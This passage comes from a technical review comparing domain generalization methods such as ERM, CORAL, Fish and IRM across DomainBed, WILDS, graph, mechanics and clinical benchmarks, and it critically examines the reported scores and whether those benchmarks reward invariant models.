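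Leaving out Colored MNIST and using training-domain validation removes the setting in which Fishr had its large lead. The later DomainBed scores, averaged over the five remaining real datasets, are then 64.6% for CORAL, 64.0% for Fishr, 63.9% for Fish, 63.3% for ERM, 61.9% for V-REx and 61.6% for IRM.

A table in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows how far published scores for the same method can differ. It covers PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet with a ResNet-50 and training-domain validation. Here are its averages next to those from Ramé and colleagues' scores on the same four datasets:

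| Method | Scores from Ramé and colleagues | Scores from the 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| IRM | 57.3 | 52.2 |
| CORAL | 61.0 | 58.1 |
| Fishr | 60.6 | 60.8 |

CORAL goes from 1.2 points above ERM to 1.7 below it, while ERM's score stays the same. Fishr's scores on PACS, TerraIncognita and DomainNet are identical in both sources, so the newer table may combine new runs with older published figures. This makes its comparison of CORAL and Fishr less reliable than its format suggests.

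Changing the network had a larger effect than adding most of the penalties. In the same 2026 table, plain ERM with DeiT-S/16, a small vision transformer, averages 61.9%, 2.1 points more than ERM with the ResNet-50 and 1.1 more than Fishr. It gains 5.6 points on OfficeHome and 5.7 on DomainNet but loses 5.2 on TerraIncognita, so it is not better for every kind of shift.

The ERM baseline has also improved since 2020. According to *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), Teterwak and colleagues strengthened it considerably with ERM++, which warms up the classifier head before fine-tuning the rest, controls which parts of the network to fine-tune, and averages the weights. A penalty that beats the 2020 baseline by half a point may not beat ERM++.

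Freezing the pretrained network may be one reason new methods can still report clear gains. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (October 2026) reports an invariance method that beats ERM by 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome when the network is frozen. Freezing makes the objectives easy to compare, because every method uses the same features, but it also leaves ERM at 62.2% on PACS, far below the 85% to 86% it reaches with fine-tuning in DomainBed. In the same paper, with a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on PACS and photos held out, the new method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. That test covers only one held-out domain, the one most similar to ImageNet, where any method has little room to improve.

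## Results on field data, other tasks and different types of shift

DomainBed contains only images, and none of its datasets has more than six domains. A model for hospitals or wildlife surveys may have to handle hundreds of domains, and text or molecules instead of images.

### The WILDS datasets

*WILDS* (2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, each with between 5 and 120,084 domains. It includes only datasets on which a standard model does substantially worse under the shift, and leaves out candidates such as predicting sentiment in Yelp reviews by new users, where accuracy barely dropped.

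Some of the datasets test ordinary domain generalization. Others test subpopulation shift, in which every test domain also appears in the training data but in a different proportion. These are usually scored by accuracy on the worst domain. The satellite dataset FMoW combines the two, because its test images come from later years and the score is the accuracy in the worst region. An ordinary model reaches 55.3% on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa.

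Each dataset comes with a default network, training settings and a metric, so that methods differ only in how they train. Shi and colleagues tested Fish on six of the ten:

| Dataset | Task | Domains | Network | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area, from satellite images | 23 countries, urban and rural | ResNet-18 | Correlation with measured wealth |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or normal tissue | 5 hospitals | DenseNet-121 | Average accuracy |
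| FMoW | Land use, from satellite images | 16 years in 5 regions | DenseNet-121 | Accuracy in the worst region |
| CivilComments | Toxic or harmless online comments | 16 demographic groups | BERT, a language model | Accuracy in the worst group |
| iWildCam | Animal species in camera-trap photos | 323 cameras | ResNet-50 | Macro F1 |
| Amazon | Star rating of a product review | 2,586 reviewers | BERT | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |

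Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species and averages the scores over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. On iWildCam, *WILDS* reports a macro F1 for ERM of 47.0 on cameras from the training data and 31.0 on new cameras.

### Fish, CORAL and IRM on WILDS

These are the scores from the 2021 paper by Shi and colleagues, in percent except for PovertyMap. The ERM column holds the benchmark's own results, with the spread over random seeds:

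| Dataset | ERM | Fish | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 74.7 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| FMoW | 32.8 ± 0.5 | 34.6 | 31.0 | 33.5 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 72.8 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| iWildCam | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 22.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 |
| Amazon | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 53.3 | 52.9 | 52.4 |

Fish has the highest score on the first four datasets. Its largest gain over ERM is on CivilComments, where a classifier can do well on average by treating any mention of certain identities as a sign of toxicity. The benchmark therefore scores each of the 16 combinations of eight identities and two labels, and Fish used these 16 groups as its training domains. Fish takes one batch from each group it visits, so a small group probably counts as much in training as a large one.

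Changing the group proportions alone brings much of the gain. Reweighting the groups without any penalty reaches 66.2%, closing 10 of the 17 points between ERM and Fish, and group DRO reaches 69.1%. IRM and CORAL do no better than reweighting. Fish leads group DRO by 3.7 points, about twice group DRO's spread over seeds. The effect of aligned gradients cannot be separated from that of the sampling using these scores.

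The gain on Camelyon17 is less certain. ERM's accuracy varies by 6.4 points between seeds, and by 12.1 points in Shi and colleagues' own reruns. They report a spread of 0.07 for Fish, which probably means 7 points written as a fraction, since their appendix gives 6.0. If so, with ten seeds per method, Fish's lead of 4.4 points is about 1.5 standard errors.

Fish's results also depend on the network it starts from. On five of the six datasets, Fish continued from a network that ERM had already trained. On Camelyon17, it reached 79.1% when ERM had trained on only a tenth of the data and 63.5% when ERM had trained to convergence. ERM alone reached 73.3% on the same version of the data splits.

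In that version, one hospital served for validation and another for the test, and the two ranked the methods in exactly opposite orders:

| Method | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 86.3 | 59.2 |
| IRM | 86.2 | 60.9 |
| ERM | 84.3 | 73.3 |
| Fish | 82.5 | 79.5 |

The differences between the methods on the validation hospital are small compared with the spread over seeds, but using that hospital to choose a method would have meant picking the one with the lowest test accuracy.

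On iWildCam, Fish trails ERM by 9 points and CORAL by nearly 11, though Shi and colleagues describe its performance there as similar to the best method's. In their appendix, which again uses the older splits, Fish had slightly higher accuracy than their rerun of ERM (63.2% against 63.0%) but a lower macro F1 (24.2 against 25.1), so it was worse at recognizing rare species. Their rerun of ERM scores only 25.1 in the main table, so most of the 9-point gap to the benchmark's ERM probably comes from their training setup.

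They attribute the weak results on iWildCam and Amazon to the number of domains. The older version of Amazon had 7,676 reviewers, 5,008 of them for training. Fish visits 5 of these per iteration, so it aligns 10 of about 12.5 million possible pairs. But visiting 20 domains instead of 5 left macro F1 on iWildCam at 23.7 and lowered accuracy on CivilComments from 74.3% to 72.6%.

CORAL led on DomainBed, but here it scores below ERM on four of the six datasets, by almost 11 points on Camelyon17. Its win on iWildCam is surprising, because the cameras photograph different mixes of species and feature matching should penalize that difference.

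Training on unlabelled inputs from the test domains has not closed the gaps either. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* adds unlabelled data to the benchmark and reports that domain-invariant methods, among others, had limited success. The only clear gains were on Camelyon17 and FMoW, from methods that relied heavily on data augmentation.

### Diversity shift against correlation shift

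The results might look more orderly if we sorted the datasets by type of shift. Penalties that use labels, such as V-REx and IGA, should help with correlation shift, where the relation between features and labels changes, while feature matching should help with diversity shift, where new kinds of input appear. Ye and colleagues provided the data to check this in 2021.

To measure the shifts in a real dataset, they train a network to tell training examples from test examples, given the input and its label. The network has to extract features whose joint distribution with the label differs between the two sets. They then estimate how densely each set covers the space of these features and how often each label occurs there, and plug these estimates into their formulas for the two shifts.

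They checked the method on Colored MNIST with a single training domain, in which 10% of the images had the contradicting colour. When that share rises to 90% at test, the correlation shift is 0.80 by definition, and the method estimated 0.67. At a test share of 30%, the shift is 0.20 and the estimate was 0.18. The method therefore understates large shifts but ranks shifts in the right order. MMD, which uses no labels, was 0.00 with no shift and only 0.01 at the 90% test share. It rose to 1.00 when the test digits were blue.

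Most existing datasets turned out to have mainly one type of shift. PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and Camelyon17 have diversity shift, while Colored MNIST, NICO and a modified version of CelebA have correlation shift. Ye and colleagues compared 16 methods on these seven datasets. They used DomainBed's random search but mostly a smaller network, ResNet-18. A method gets +1 on a dataset if its accuracy exceeds ERM's by more than ERM's standard error, −1 if it falls below by more than that, and 0 otherwise. Its score is the sum of these values.

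On the datasets with diversity shift, the accuracies in percent were:

| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Camelyon17 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 94.7 | 0 |
| MMD | 81.7 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.9 | +2 |
| CORAL | 81.6 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.2 | 0 |
| DANN | 81.1 | 62.9 | 39.5 | 94.9 | −2 |
| IGA | 80.9 | 63.6 | 41.3 | 95.1 | 0 |
| V-REx | 81.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 94.1 | −1 |
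| IRM | 81.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 | 95.0 | −1 |
| AND-mask | 79.5 | 62.0 | 39.8 | 95.3 | −2 |

MMD is the only feature-matching method with a positive score, but that score is misleading. MMD beats ERM on three datasets by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 points and loses on one by 4.3 points, so its average over the four datasets is below ERM's. ERM's standard error on PACS was 0.0, so any difference counted there. This table does not support the claim that matching features helps with diversity shift.

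ERM scored 94.7% on Camelyon17, 24 points higher than in the WILDS comparison. This gap is far larger than any gain from a penalty on this dataset. The two protocols differ in at least the network, which started from ImageNet weights for the 94.7% result.

On the datasets with correlation shift, the results were:

| Method | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 | 0 |
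| V-REx | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 | +1 |
| IRM | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 | 0 |
| IGA | 29.7 | 86.2 | 71.0 | −1 |
| AND-mask | 27.2 | 86.2 | 71.2 | −2 |
| MMD | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 | −1 |
| CORAL | 30.0 | 86.3 | 70.8 | −1 |
| DANN | 24.5 | 86.0 | 69.4 | −3 |

V-REx and group DRO were the only methods with a positive score here, and only because of their results on Colored MNIST. On the photographs in CelebA and NICO, no penalty that uses labels was clearly better than ERM. But the low scores of CORAL and DANN are consistent with the idea that matching features without labels fails under correlation shift.

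MMD's 50.7% on Colored MNIST is probably not evidence against this, because a network that has learned nothing gets about 50%. ERM scores far below that because it relies on colour. Ye and colleagues used test-domain validation on this dataset, so the search probably picked an MMD network that a strong penalty had kept from learning. V-REx beats chance by only 6 points, compared with almost 19 in Krueger and colleagues' original experiment.

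*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested adaptation methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST with very little unlabelled data from the target domain. Most of the existing methods generalized poorly, and some did worse than ERM. The paper suggests that this happens because matching feature distributions often aligns the background or the colour instead of the features that determine the label.

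The 2021 comparison did not include Fish or Fishr. Ye and colleagues warn that the scores indicate only relative robustness. They also say they could not tell whether the results on datasets with the same type of shift follow any compelling pattern.

### Regression, graphs and clinical data

Most tests of the penalties use classification. Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022), in *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, ran ERM, IRM, risk extrapolation and IGA on regression tasks. (They describe all ten WILDS datasets as classification, but PovertyMap predicts a number.)

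Their data turn each MNIST digit into a block of material, with the digit as a stiff region in a soft background. The model has to predict how much elastic energy the block stores when something stretches it in both directions. In the test of covariate shift, the domains differ in the stiffness of the digit relative to the background:

| Domain | Stiffness ratio | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 100 | 2,500 |
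| Training 2 | 90 | 2,500 |
| Test 1 | 75 | 2,000 |
| Test 2 | 50 | 2,000 |

At any of these ratios the digit barely deforms and the background does nearly all the stretching, so the stored energy hardly depends on the ratio. A model that generalizes must learn to ignore the ratio. The test domains also vary in the same direction as the training domains but further, which is the situation V-REx assumes. Yuan and colleagues report that the three methods beat ERM in most of their experiments, which also covered changes in the mechanism and biased sampling. They still see a need for methods robust to several kinds of shift. The shifts in these simulations are much cleaner than those in field data.

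On graphs, V-REx is close to ERM. GOOD's *Leaderboard*, which belongs to a benchmark for graph data, lists accuracies on GOOD-Motif, where the domains differ in either the base structure of the graphs or their size. Each case has one version with covariate shift and one with concept shift. The figures are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations:

| Domains differ in | Shift | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
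|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base structure | Covariate | 63.8 ± 10.4 | 59.9 ± 11.5 | 66.5 ± 4.0 |
| Base structure | Concept | 81.3 ± 0.7 | 80.4 ± 0.8 | 81.3 ± 0.8 |
| Size | Covariate | 53.5 ± 4.1 | 53.7 ± 4.1 | 54.5 ± 3.4 |
| Size | Concept | 70.8 ± 0.8 | 70.2 ± 0.6 | 70.6 ± 1.2 |

The largest gain is 2.7 points, less than one standard error of the difference. It also appears under covariate shift, although a penalty that uses labels should have its advantage under concept shift.

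*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added spurious correlations of varying strength to clinical data and reversed them in the test environment. Domain generalization methods significantly outperformed ERM only when the correlation was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and scored below chance at test. Even then, they performed far worse than a model trained on data without the added correlation.

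### Whether the benchmarks reward invariance

The near-ties with ERM could mean that the penalties fail to produce invariant models. They could also mean that invariant models have nothing to gain on these datasets. Colored MNIST shows when an invariant model wins. Suppose a model follows colour on a share $t$ of the images and shape on the rest, and colour contradicts the label on a share $p$ of the held-out images. Its accuracy is

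$$0.75 + 0.10\,t \;\text{ in training}, \qquad 0.75 + (0.25 - p)\,t \;\text{ in the held-out domain.}$$

With $p = 0.9$, every increase in training accuracy lowers held-out accuracy, and the shape rule is 65 points more accurate than the colour rule. With $p = 0.3$, it is only 5 points more accurate. With $p = 0.2$, colour is less reliable than in the pooled training data but still predicts the label better than shape does, so the invariant model is less accurate than ERM even though the correlation has shifted.

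Several papers argue that common benchmarks are closer to the last case than to the first. According to *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), the features that distinguish domains in standard sets such as Office and VLCS do not correlate with the classes. A model may use drawing style along with content, but style alone does not predict whether the object is a dog. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that FMoW and the DomainBed datasets other than Colored MNIST contain no explicit spurious correlations that reverse at test time. Waterbirds and CelebA have such correlations but no unseen test domain. Colored MNIST has both, but *Spawrious* calls it over-simplistic.

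Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, propose a way to recognize the problem from test results. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on held-back data from the training domains are also more accurate on the test domain, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". They derive conditions under which a shift can reliably show whether a model relies on spurious features, and prove that a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies should not appear under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks do have this correlation, so a method that removes spurious features is unlikely to show its benefit on them.

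Even if the line for the whole test set slopes upward, an invariant model may do better on part of that set. Suppose 90% of the held-out digits are coloured as in the pooled training data and the other 10% as in the reversed domain. A colour-only model is then right on 77.5% of all held-out images and a shape-only model on 75%. On the reversed images alone, the colour-only model is right on 10% and the shape-only model on 75%.

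Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such parts in real benchmarks. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, with different architectures, starting weights and settings.
2. Record which test examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Fix a subset size and use gradient descent to find the test examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy in the training domains.
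4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the selection.

The table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower:

| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
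| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| TerraIncognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The small share for PACS fits the near-ties between the penalties and ERM on that dataset, and the large share for CivilComments fits the gains that Fish and group DRO made there. The shares do not explain every result, because CORAL and IRM did worse than ERM on Camelyon17.

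A negative correlation can also arise without any spurious feature. In Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are flipped. If a model ignores colour and recognizes the shape correctly on a share $s$ of the images, its overall accuracy is $0.25 + 0.5\,s$, which rises with $s$, but its accuracy on the images with flipped labels is $1 - s$. A search for examples on which better models do worse would therefore find exactly the mislabelled ones.

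Salaudeen and colleagues argue that their method does not confuse spurious correlations with label noise or general difficulty, because the most misclassified examples have a correlation near zero. This check is not decisive, since accuracy varies little between models on examples that almost all of them get wrong, which leaves little to correlate. The content of the subsets is better evidence. In TerraIncognita, 1,000 selected images have a correlation of −0.77, against 0.89 for the whole test set. The selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. The images left out resemble the training data, such as centred bobcats in daylight. In the X-rays, models with higher overall accuracy did worse on patients with pleural conditions and an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest).

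In their preprint's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues state that accuracy on the line is often an artifact of pooling different kinds of test examples. In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, they say only that it can be one.
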